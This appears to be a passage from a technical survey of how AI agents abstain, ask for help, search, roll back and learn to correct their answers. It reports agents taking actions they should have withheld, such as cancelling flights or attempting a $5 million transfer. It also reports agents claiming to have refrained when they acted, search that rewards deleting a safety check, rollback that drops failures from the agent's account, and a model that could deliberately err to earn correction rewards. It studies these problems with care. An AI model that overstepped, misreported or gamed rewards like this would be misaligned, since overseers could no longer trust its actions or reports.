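The top two models have nearly the same paired score, but an overseer who fears harmful actions more than unfinished work would choose Claude Opus 4.7, the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting. Progress on one skill did not carry over to the other. Abstention accuracy rose by 13 points in newer Claude models and 22 points in newer Gemini models, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining. The tests did not include later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

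Under the threshold rule, a model should be more cautious when an error would have worse consequences, but the models showed little sign of this. They abstained correctly in 58.5 percent of cases when the task would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8 percent when it only involved getting information. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67 percent of pairs correct) and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted (28 percent).

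The agents failed in ways that would look very different to an overseer. In 19.7 percent of the runs that called for abstention, the agent simply went ahead. In 17.8 percent it held back but did not say so, which does no damage but gives nobody a reason to step in. In 2.6 percent (115 runs) it acted and then claimed to have refrained. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

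More information would not have prevented most of these failures. When the warning sign appeared during the task, 74 percent of failing agents had received it in a tool's output before they went ahead. The exact scores are less certain, because each model attempted each task only once, and language models wrote the tasks and judged the replies. However, three human annotators rated 94 to 98 percent of a sample of pairs as well designed.

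### Requesting help under a budget

The threshold rule treats each decision separately, but in a long task, help at one step affects how much help the agent needs later. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, using a simulated household described in text, where an agent had to find objects that people might have moved. They trained a *process reward model*, which estimates the chance of eventual success from each state. On the harder tasks, it predicted with 90 percent accuracy whether GPT-4o-mini's attempts would succeed.

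The estimated chance of success was much less useful for deciding when to call for help. A small Llama model called a stronger model whenever the estimate fell below a threshold. The stronger model took a step and the estimate rose, but once the small model resumed, it soon got stuck again and made another call. On the harder tasks, this did no better than calling at random moments.

Their solution puts a price, r, on each request. Success earns 1, and every request subtracts r. In each state, the agent should ask for help if

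Δp > r × ΔM

Here Δp is the increase in the chance of success from asking now, and ΔM is the increase in the expected number of requests, including later ones. Suppose help raises the chance of success from 40 to 70 percent and the expected number of requests from 0.5 to 1.2. Asking is then worthwhile if the penalty per request is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the small model would soon get stuck again, ΔM is larger and asking now is less worthwhile. The algorithm as printed also multiplies each number of requests by the matching chance of success, which would raise the limit in this example to about 0.47.

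To apply the rule, the researchers ran the small model on training tasks, gave it help at random moments, and recorded how often each state led to each other state. *Tabular reinforcement learning* uses such a table to calculate the best choice in every state, which took minutes and needed no further attempts. They repeated the calculation with different prices until the expected number of requests matched the budget. Finally, they trained another language model to imitate the resulting policy, so that it could also handle states missing from the table. These are the results on the harder tasks:

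| Policy | Requests per task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 30.0 |
| Request when estimated chance is low | 1.0 | 42.5 |
| Request at random | 1.1 | 47.5 |
| Trained policy | 1.0 | 62.5 |
| Help at every step | 7.8 | 67.5 |

The trained policy gained most of the benefit of constant help with about an eighth of the requests. There were only 40 test tasks, so its lead over random requests was just six tasks. When the help came from a search procedure instead of a stronger model, the lead shrank to one task. The policy also didn't keep reliably to its request budget. One version was expected to make 1.1 requests per task but made 2.2, which would double the workload of anyone answering them.

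### Handing over partway through an answer

A model could also hand over while it is still writing. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which evidence arrives step by step and one must decide when to stop waiting for more. After a small model writes each token of its answer, a program uses signals such as entropy to update the estimated probability that the finished answer will be correct.

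The update multiplies the odds of success by how common the signal is in correct answers divided by how common it is in wrong ones. A 60 percent chance of success is odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal that is three times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones reduces those odds to 0.5 to 1, or a 33 percent chance.

Suppose a stronger model would be right with probability q, handing over costs γ, a wrong answer costs L, and each further token from the small model costs κ. If the only choices at token t are to hand over now or to finish alone, the small model should hand over when its estimated chance is below

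τ_t = q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

At the last token, with q = 1, the threshold is 1 − c_l/c_w. Earlier thresholds are higher because finishing alone takes more tokens. In Shaikh's simulation, the threshold falls from 0.828 at the first token to 0.75 at the last. Since the estimate starts at 0.60, the rule hands over 62 percent of questions after a single token.

That is too hasty, because the small model could also write one more token and then decide. Each token costs only 0.002 in the simulation and brings new evidence. Shaikh therefore calculates the best threshold for the last token and works backwards. This threshold rises slowly from 0.02 to 0.08 for most of the answer, then jumps to 0.75 at the end. With it, 96.0 percent of answers were correct and the small model handed over 40 percent of questions. A constant threshold, tuned by trial, reached 95.8 percent at the same cost, so the main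 advantage of the time-varying threshold was that it needed no tuning.

Only theory and simulation support the time-varying threshold, because Shaikh's one test with real models used constant thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B handed over 37 percent of 257 short programming tasks to the 7B version, on average 29 percent of the way through. Accuracy rose from 62.3 to 74.7 percent for about the same number of tokens, although tokens from the larger model take more compute to produce. Min and colleagues tested their policy with real models, but only in the simulated household. In both studies a computer provided the help, so neither shows how the policies would work with a person helping.

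Both policies depend on the estimated chance of success. Shaikh proves that, for the simpler rule, the average loss from bad estimates is at most L times the average error in the estimate. In the shop, that limit is $100 × 0.22, or $22 per patch, slightly more than the actual loss of $20. Such errors could also mislead an overseer. In the simulation, when 30 percent of wrong answers produced the same signals as correct ones, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent and handovers fell from 47 to 37 percent. An overseer who counted only requests for help might conclude that the agent had improved.

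### How often deployed agents stop

Two field studies of Claude Code differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent) or to clarify a vague request (13 percent). Users interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent).

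Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found the opposite in logs of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had chosen to share. Most of the sessions were with Claude Code, which asked for clarification in 3.0 to 3.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Users interrupted it more often, in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns. They also objected to its work after about 46 percent of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting the result or reporting a failure.

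The studies cover different users and periods and may count stops differently. Developers who publish their logs are early adopters, and many of them give detailed instructions, so the agent may have less to ask about. Anthropic's sample is far larger, but the company was studying its own product and used Claude for the labelling. Neither study measured whether the agent stopped at the right moments. The frequent objections suggest that the agent makes many mistakes without asking first, though asking would not have prevented all of them.

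*PersonaCUABench* (2026) gives some evidence on whether agents ask about the right things. Its simulated users often leave requirements out of their requests, mostly when they want information. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5 percent of cases (23.0 and 11.8 percent). Of the 609 questions asked by all models, 24 percent were about something the user had left out and 53 percent were about something the user had already said. Agents were better at pausing on request. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked before acting in 78 percent of cases where the user wanted to review the action, and in 16 percent of cases where the user had told them to go ahead.

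### The cost of asking too much

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measure how much an agent's questions burden users with a *user-attention cost*. Each question adds 1 unit, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is not worth asking, for example because the user has already answered it. Two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the one with the higher total more tiring 75 percent of the time. Pointless questions had the most effect on how tiring a conversation seemed, and the number of words in the questions had little.

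The researchers then limited how many questions eight models could ask simulated customers. The table compares each limit with no limit, under which the models scored 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved (%) | Points lost | Benefit of asking kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 7.1 | 49 |
| 2 | 52 | 4.0 | 71 |
| 3 | 36 | 2.8 | 80 |

The losses look small partly because the agents earned many of their points without asking anything. Prompting the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions required by only 16 percent. The models also gained very different amounts from each question. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

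Checking each question before sending it saved a further 13 percent. The model compared the question with a record of the user's earlier answers and dropped it if the record or a tool could supply the answer. This removed 20 percent of the least useful questions and 5 percent of the most useful. Without the record, the check removed good and bad questions alike.

Agents can ask too few questions. In a simulated online shop, customers held back about seven requirements each, and even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31 percent of them. A fixed limit is also risky when one mistake could be expensive, because an agent that has used up its questions carries on without asking. The experiment exempted confirmations required by company policy, and a real deployment would need a similar exception. If wrongly deleting a customer's data costs the shop $10,000 and a review costs $10, the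 confidence threshold is 0.999, and an agent below it should ask however many questions it has already used.

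## Tree search and rollback as ways to reconsider a plan

An agent that doubts its plan can compare other plans, return to an earlier point and continue from there instead of handing the decision to a person. A search algorithm organises this by keeping a tree of the options the agent has tried and recording how promising each one looked. Going back is easy in games and puzzles, but it takes some care on a live website, where a few actions can't be undone.

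### Monte Carlo tree search

Each node in the tree is a situation, and each branch is an action that leads to another. *Monte Carlo tree search* grows the tree by repeating four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the root, which is the current situation, the program follows the highest-scoring branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds nodes for the actions available there.
3. Simulation: it estimates the value of a new node, either by playing on from it or by asking a language model how promising it looks.
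4. Backpropagation: it passes this value back along the path and updates the visit count and average value of each branch.

When its search budget runs out, the program takes the most-visited or highest-valued action from the root. It then starts a new search from the resulting state.

Selection has to divide the visits between branches that have done well and branches the program hardly knows. Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, give the standard rule, known as UCT. In state s, the program picks the action a with the highest value of

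Q(s, a) + C × √(ln N(s) ÷ N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the action so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the program chose the action there. The second term is large for actions with few visits, and the constant C sets its weight.

Suppose the shop's coding agent is choosing between deleting the expiry check and comparing dates in the customer's time zone. It can try both in a private copy of the software. On the first visit to each, deleting the check looks better, with a value of 0.8 against 0.5. With C at 0.5, the search continues like this:

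| Total visits | Deletion: average (visits) | Time zones: average (visits) | Deletion: score | Time zones: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 (1) | 0.50 (1) | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.45 (2) | 0.50 (1) | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.45 (2) | 0.60 (2) | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.45 (2) | 0.70 (3) | 0.90 | 1.07 |

The third visit follows the deletion further and finds that a test fails because expired codes work again. This visit returns a value of 0.1, which lowers the deletion's average to 0.45. The next two visits go to the time-zone plan and return 0.7 and 0.9. If the search stopped here, the agent would choose the time-zone plan, although it preferred the deletion at the start. The search can still return to the deletion, because the deletion's score rises while it goes unvisited. If the time-zone plan's average stayed at 0.70, the search would try the deletion again after ten visits in total.

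Agents built on language models often use a variant called PUCT, which also takes account of P(a|s), the probability that the model proposes the action:

Q(s, a) + C × P(a|s) × √N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

This saves a lot of time when the model initially favors a good action, but the search can take a very long time to recover when the model favors a bad one. Suppose the model gives the deletion a probability of 0.9 and the time-zone plan 0.1, C is 1, and an untried action has a value of 0. If the deletion returns 0.45 every time, the search visits it 36 times before trying the time-zone plan once.

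Looking several steps ahead also helps an agent avoid actions that bring an immediate reward but cause harm later. In the text adventure Zork1, opening a trapdoor earns points immediately but leads to the character's death. An agent that considered only the next reward would open it, while a search that continues past the trapdoor reaches the death and lowers the value of that branch. In Shi and colleagues' version of the search, a language model also writes a short note on each death, and the notes change the probabilities it gives to actions in later simulations. The agent can learn from deaths in this way because the game can restart after each one.

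### Comparing expected and actual results

*EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies tree search to web tasks with GPT-4o. The benchmark, VisualWebArena, has 910 tasks on copies of a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. At each page, GPT-4o proposes up to five actions. The search tries them, and GPT-4o rates the chance of success from the pages that follow. In one version, GPT-4o argues first that the situation is promising, then that it isn't, and then judges between the two arguments.

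Reflective MCTS adds a step after each task. The program picks the three actions for which GPT-4o's predicted value differed most from the value the search found. For each one, GPT-4o describes the page it expected and compares it with the page that appeared. In one example, it typed "red Toyota" into a search box and expected a list of red Toyotas, but the page showed something else. GPT-4o then writes a short lesson about the website. The program stores the lesson and retrieves up to two relevant ones when a later task reaches a similar page. The lessons therefore help only with later tasks.

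The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on each site. Token use is relative to GPT-4o without search.

| Method | Classifieds | Forum | Shop | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.6 | 13.8 | 23.2 | 1 |
| Ordinary tree search | 37.6 | 23.8 | 29.4 | 7.2–9.5 |
| With stored lessons | 40.2 | 25.2 | 31.9 | 7.3–7.6 |
| With stored lessons and debate | 41.0 | 28.7 | 32.3 | 7.4–10.1 |

Most of the improvement came from search. The full method solved 33.7 percent of the 910 tasks, compared with 30.2 percent without the lessons about actions and 21.9 percent without search. It used 9.3 times as many tokens as the version without search, or about six times as many per solved task. The gain was larger on difficult tasks. Success doubled from 11.6 to 23.6 percent on tasks that would take a person ten or more steps, and rose from 42.4 to 49.3 percent on the easiest tasks.

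### What remains without the search

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of its searches to test whether it could do the tasks without the search program. *Imitation learning* trained it only on the actions that the search finally chose. *Exploratory learning* trained it on the search itself, including dead ends, value estimates and returns to earlier pages. The table shows results on a version of the 234 classified-ads tasks without images.

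| Version of GPT-4o | Tokens | Solved, training tasks (%) | Solved, other tasks (%) | Solved, all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no search | 2.4 | – | – | 22.2 |
| Untrained, with search | 9.6 | – | – | 32.1 |
| Imitation learning, no search | 2.5 | 80.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 |
| Exploratory learning, no search | 3.6 | 80.0 | 18.6 | 27.8 |

According to the paper, exploratory learning kept 87 percent of the search's performance (27.8 divided by 32.1). That figure includes the 35 tasks it was trained on, of which it solved 28. It solved 18.6 percent of the rest, less than untrained GPT-4o solved overall, but the rest were probably harder because the researchers had chosen training tasks on which the search seemed to do well. Its lead over imitation learning on new tasks is also uncertain, because its "other tasks" include 30 that imitation learning had trained on. In a separate comparison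 on 169 tasks new to both, Yu and colleagues found that both did better than untrained GPT-4o when they could take more actions, and that exploratory learning gained more from them.

The trained model learned to back out of dead ends without a search program. In one task, it searched the site for a coffee maker with a touch screen, and the first result was a sofa. It concluded that the site's search function might be unreliable and went back to use the category filters. Agent-R, another training method, also uses tree search to produce examples of recovery.

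### Search run by a program or by the model

Monte Carlo tree search uses a fixed formula to decide when to leave a path, and someone has to set the formula's exploration constant, C. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) replaces the formula by having the language model decide at each step whether to continue or try something else. If the model continues, it rates the available actions and takes the best one, and the program puts the others in a queue. If it tries something else, the program gives it the highest-rated option in the queue.

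They tested the method on Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and on small Sudoku puzzles. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Puzzle | GPT-4o, tree search | GPT-4o, self-directed | o3-mini, tree search | o3-mini, self-directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 5 numbers | 60.0 | 63.2 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Countdown, 7 numbers | 32.6 | 47.4 | 41.1 | 78.9 |
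| Sudoku, 4×4 | 100 | 96.8 | 90.5 | 96.8 |
| Sudoku, 6×6 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 25.3 |

The self-directed search did much better than tree search on the hardest puzzles, particularly with the stronger model, partly because tree search depends heavily on C. The table uses a C of 0.5, the best of three values; with C at 1, GPT-4o's success on the 4×4 Sudoku fell from 100 to 2.2 percent. If 0.5 did not suit o3-mini, the comparison with that model may somewhat understate how well tree search can perform.

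These puzzles make it easier for a model to judge its own progress, because it sees the whole board and a list of legal moves. Coding agents' judgments of half-finished patches were often little better than chance, so the agents might leave good paths and stay on bad ones. Both models are also old by late 2026, and newer ones may judge their progress better.

Some evidence from web tasks favours having a program keep track of the plan. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Chen et al., 2026) organises a plan as an AND/OR tree. An AND node succeeds only if all its sub-goals succeed, for example searching for coffee filters and then limiting the price to $50. An OR node succeeds if any one of its alternatives works. The program goes through the tree and records failures, and it calls the language model only for specific jobs, such as splitting a goal into parts or repairing a failed one. If a sub-goal of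 an AND node fails, the program drops the remaining sub-goals and asks the model to repair the node. After too many failed repairs, it removes the node and reports the failure to the level above.

This agent solved 53 percent of 630 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentOccam, in which the model manages its own plan tree, solved 46 percent with the same model. The program-run tree gave no overall advantage with Kimi-k2, which Lobo and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker planning. In tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 on difficult shopping tasks, 37 percent of repairs got a failed node working again, and repairs left at least 88 percent of the plan unchanged.

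An overseer can read such a tree, find the sub-goal that went wrong and insert a better one before the agent continues. The structure also seems to make failures easier to diagnose. On 15 tasks that both agents failed, two language-model judges preferred the diagnosis based on the AND/OR tree in 82 and 75 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. However, removing a node from the plan doesn't undo what the agent has already done on the website, such as placing an order.

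### When the evaluator is wrong

A search averages out an evaluator's random errors, but it can't correct a consistent one. Suppose the evaluator at the shop checks only whether the customer's discount code works again. Deleting the expiry check always makes the code work, so every visit returns 0.9 and the search keeps selecting the deletion. After a hundred visits, the deletion has a high average, and an overseer could take the visit count for strong evidence in its favor, even though every visit repeated the same error.

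More searching can make the final choice worse. Suppose 2 percent of the plans an agent might consider are wrong but score higher than any correct plan. An agent that compares 5 plans has a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of these, and an agent that compares 50 has a 64 percent chance. Either agent will choose a wrong plan whenever it finds one.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews research on tree search methods and reports that, in practice, additional search can lower accuracy when the evaluator is only weakly related to correctness. Search works best when a program can reliably check the result, as with numerical answers or unit tests. In these cases, gains of 10 to 40 percent over the model's single best attempt are common. Search usually adds little to open-ended writing, and a large search budget is mostly wasted on easy problems.

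An evaluator built on the same model as the agent also tends to misread the same things. Yu and colleagues inspected 80 of their search trees and traced most errors to GPT-4o's poor understanding of pages and pictures. In one type of error, GPT-4o mistook the cheapest item on the current page for the cheapest on the site. Searching further along such a branch doesn't help if GPT-4o repeats the mistake when it rates every later page. Having GPT-4o argue both sides raised the success rate by 1.6 points on average, but slightly lowered it on the easiest tasks, apparently because GPT-4o tried to avoid problems that didn't exist.

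In Herr and colleagues' tests, tree search solved fewer 4×4 Sudokus with o3-mini than with the weaker GPT-4o. They suspect a similar problem, that o3-mini overestimated the value of positions and so explored less well.

### Returning to an earlier web page

An agent that compares two actions by trying them has to return to the page where it chose between them. The simplest way is to reload the starting page and repeat every action up to that point. This is slow, and it can fail when pages change between visits. In a trial by Yu and colleagues, 40 percent of 20 tasks had errors because buttons and links had different identifiers after the agent went back. Matching the buttons and links by their descriptions reduced this to 10 percent. Some changes were permanent because the site stored the agent's search history in a database that the researchers couldn't reset.

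*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents a search designed around these problems. It distinguishes temporary state, such as scroll position, open tabs and half-filled forms, from persistent state, such as the site's database and the browser's cookies. *Safe* actions change only temporary state, so the agent can reverse them. *Destructive* actions are any that change persistent state, from posting a comment to deleting an account.

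To go back, WebOperator jumps to the nearest *checkpoint*, a page that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh. From there, it repeats only the last few steps, such as scrolling or filling in a field. It does this in a second browser tab and compares each page with a snapshot from the first visit. If a page doesn't match, it abandons the attempt and stays where it was.

WebOperator uses simple rules to identify destructive actions. Before acting, it flags presses of the Enter key and clicks on buttons, except those with labels such as "back" or "search". After acting, it checks the browser's network traffic for POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests, which usually change something on the server, whereas GET requests normally only fetch data. Only about 37 percent of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive. After a destructive action, WebOperator marks all earlier states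 as unreachable and starts a new tree from the current page. The search also puts off destructive actions until it has explored safer options.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator solved 54.6 percent of WebArena's 812 tasks, and about 40 percent of its successes involved going back at least once. Its success rate was 24.4 percent with a budget of 5 steps and 42.7 percent with 10, so it made good use of longer searches. A test on 155 of the tasks shows which parts mattered:

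| Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Several candidate actions, no tree search | 54.8 |
| With simple tree search | 51.6 |
| With checkpoints and handling of destructive actions | 51.6 |
| With the rule for choosing the next action | 58.7 |
| With trial runs in a second tab | 60.0 |

Simple tree search did slightly worse than no tree search. Ranking actions by safety and progress as well as estimated value produced the largest gain. Adding the second tab solved only two more tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The second tab may mainly help by preventing harm, which success rates don't measure.

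Even so, the second tab gives limited protection. It uses the same browser and account, so anything the agent submits there reaches the real site. If both sets of rules miss a destructive action, such as a link that cancels a subscription through a GET request, WebOperator could repeat that action while backtracking. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may fail on unusual pages, but they consider the second tab a reliable backup.

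### Restoring the agent's context and files

An agent working on files can go back more reliably, because a program can save them. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's *context* (the text its language model receives as input) and the files in its working directory each time the model is about to make a decision. The agent can list these checkpoints and choose one. The program then restores the context and files, and adds the agent's note on what it learned from the failed attempt. It takes the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running them again, which avoids repeating their side effects.

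The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements that an automatic checker tests in order. When the agent submits its work, the checker describes the first requirement the work fails to meet. A run ends when the agent completes the assignment or fails the same requirement five times in a row. The researchers compared AgentRewind with simply continuing, with starting over with notes on earlier failures, and with continuing while a second model reviews every action and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

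| Strategy | GPT-5.4, solved (%) | GPT-5.4 mini, solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Start over with notes | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| Continue with safety review | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

AgentRewind's lead over restarting was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.4 mini. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind solved 83.1 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for continuing and 70.8 percent for restarting. Its lead over continuing was much smaller there.

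One assignment shows why it matters how far back an agent goes. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a folder of images, without changing six files that someone had deliberately corrupted for testing. It repaired the library correctly but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When it continued from there, it could make new corrupted files but not recover the originals. When it started over, it got the files back but lost the repaired library, and 26 attempts didn't meet every requirement. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept the repair, changed the setting and finished the assignment.

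Restoring only part of the earlier state can be worse than not rolling back at all. The table shows GPT-5.4's results when the researchers removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8 |
| Context not restored | 65.9 |
| No note from the failed attempt | 51.2 |
| Files not restored | 43.9 |
| Never goes back | 62.2 |

If the program restores the context but not the files, the agent's record no longer matches its working directory. The agent may edit a function that the failed attempt already changed, and its only warning is the note it wrote. Without that note, it has no memory of the failure and may well repeat it.

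The agent also had considerable help noticing that it was stuck. After each rejected submission, it received a description of a failed requirement and a prompt to decide whether to repair its work or go back. Zhuang and colleagues list this dependence on outside checks as a limitation. In a further test, they took 50 runs that had already failed five times in a row, told the agent about the repeated failure and gave it another chance. It finished 30 percent of them with AgentRewind and 8 percent without. Because the agent knew it had failed in both cases, these results provide little evidence of how often an agent would go back on its own initiative.

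Rolling back also removes the failed attempt from the agent's context, except for the note the agent wrote for its own use. Its closing message may therefore leave out the failure without any intent to hide it. AgentRewind logs every attempt outside the agent's context, and an overseer who wants to know what went wrong should read that log.

### Reversible and destructive actions

Whether an agent can undo an action depends on both the action and where its effects occur. AgentRewind can restore a file deleted from its working directory because it has a copy. The same data deleted from the shop's live database can be recovered only if the shop has a backup. Neither AgentRewind nor WebOperator can take back an email, a payment or a request to another company's server. A correction, such as refunding a mistaken charge, can reduce the harm, but the customer will still have seen the charge.

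Tree search is dangerous when it carries out real actions to find out how good they are. Under UCT, an action with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every available action at least once before it repeats any. If the shop's agent were deciding whether to refund an order or cancel it, the search would do both and then compare the results. This does no harm on benchmarks, where the websites are copies that researchers can reset. Searching also multiplies the number of actions the agent takes. If one action in a hundred is destructive but unrecognised as such, the chance of carrying one out rises from 18 percent for an agent that takes 20 actions to 87 percent for a search that tries 200.

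A safer way to assess a destructive action is to simulate it. The best simulation is a full copy of the environment, such as a test version of the shop with its own database and no connection to real customers. If there is no copy, a language model can predict what would happen. In InferAct, described by Dihan and colleagues, a second language model simulates the effects of an action and warns the user before a risky one is carried out. The model's knowledge of the environment limits how accurate its predictions can be. The lessons in Yu and colleagues' system came from pages that GPT-4o had failed to predict, so a simulation by GPT-4o would presumably have been wrong about those pages too. Similarly, a model that doesn't realise that deleting the expiry check reactivates old codes will leave that effect out of its simulation.

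Human approval doesn't depend on the agent's predictions, but it works only if the right actions reach the person. If the shop's developer had to approve everything WebOperator flags in advance, about 63 of every 100 requests would be for harmless actions. Worse, the developer would never see a destructive link that the rules don't flag. An automatic reviewer takes no human time, but the one in Zhuang and colleagues' comparison cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 34.1 percent. Some of the actions it blocked were real violations, such as an attempt to alter a reference file against the task's instructions.

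Better information about each action would reduce the number of needless requests. The developer could let the agent search freely wherever restoring a snapshot would undo every effect, and require approval for any action with effects that it wouldn't undo. The shop's agent could then try ten versions of its patch in a private copy without approval, but would need approval before putting one live or emailing customers about their discount codes. The request should include what the action will change and which alternatives the search rejected, because the agent can't roll back the action once it is approved and carried out.

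## Training a model to correct its own answers

Going back to an earlier point helps an agent only if its next attempt is better. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (October 2023) tested four models by having them answer questions, review their answers and then answer again. After two rounds of review, every model scored lower on every benchmark. GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent on school mathematics, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent on common-sense questions. The wrong options on the common-sense questions often looked relevant enough that GPT-3.5 switched to one from a right answer.

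Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The model could then revise wrong answers but could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Under this procedure, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7 percent on the same common-sense questions. Another reported gain came from a poor first prompt. In a writing task with fixed requirements, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8 without revision, and revising those answers lowered the score to 75.1.

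*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that models can correct themselves if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero, so that the model always writes its most probable next token. It tested four models on six datasets but reported no error bars. These conditions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 had lost accuracy at zero temperature with a prompt stating that the answer might be right or wrong. The 2023 results are now dated, and newer tests by Stav and colleagues found gains on some tasks and losses on others. Still, the 2023 results led researchers to ask whether training could teach models to correct themselves when prompting could not.

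### Why imitating corrections fails

The simplest training method is to collect examples of corrected answers and have the model imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The model answered many problems twice. One method, STaR, kept only the cases where the second answer corrected the first. The other, Pair-SFT, matched each wrong answer with a right one to the same problem. They also tried adding cases where both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table shows the results as percentages of 500 new problems.

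| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right answers left alone | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

No version gained more than 1.8 points from the second answer. The last version's revisions never changed whether an answer was right. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no changes.

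The other problem is *distribution mismatch*. The training examples contain the mistakes of the model that produced them, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model and worse at correcting its own. On code, Pair-SFT similarly raised success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3 to 59.8 percent, but revising its own programs lowered the trained model's accuracy from 56.1 to 54.3 percent. A developer who tested the model only on collected bugs would miss this decline and think the training had worked.

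*On-policy* training avoids the mismatch because the model learns from answers it has just given, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them did not widen. A model can earn that reward by learning to revise, or by giving the best first answer it can and repeating it. The two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems, and repeating the first answer is easier to learn.

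### SCoRe's two stages

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to discourage a model from repeating its first answer. The model answers a problem, is told that there might be an error, and answers again. It is not told whether its first answer was right. During training, a checker gives the first answer a reward r₁ and the second a reward r₂, each equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

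The first stage maximises

r₂ − β₂ × KL(first answers, original model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the original model, and β₂ sets the size of the penalty for that difference. Because the penalty keeps the first answers roughly the same, the model can increase its reward only by improving its second answers. By the time the main training begins, the model no longer tends to repeat its first answer.

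The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) − β₁ × KL(both answers, original model)

Here β₁ is much smaller than β₂, so the first answers are free to improve as well. The researchers set α to 10, which gives these rewards before the KL penalty:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for first | Bonus | Reward for second, with bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
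| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | +10 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 | −9 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was right or wrong. Without the bonus, it would earn 1 more. The bonus therefore makes the second answer count about eleven times as much as the first in training.

### Whether a wrong first answer pays

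A model could cheat by making a mistake on purpose and then correcting it, which would give it a total of 11, compared with 2 for being right both times. Such a model would worry an overseer, because its record would show many impressive corrections of errors it didn't need to make.

According to the paper's appendix, training does not directly reward this. The training update credits the words of the first answer only with r₁ and applies the bonus only to the words of the second answer. The first answer therefore receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the second answer.

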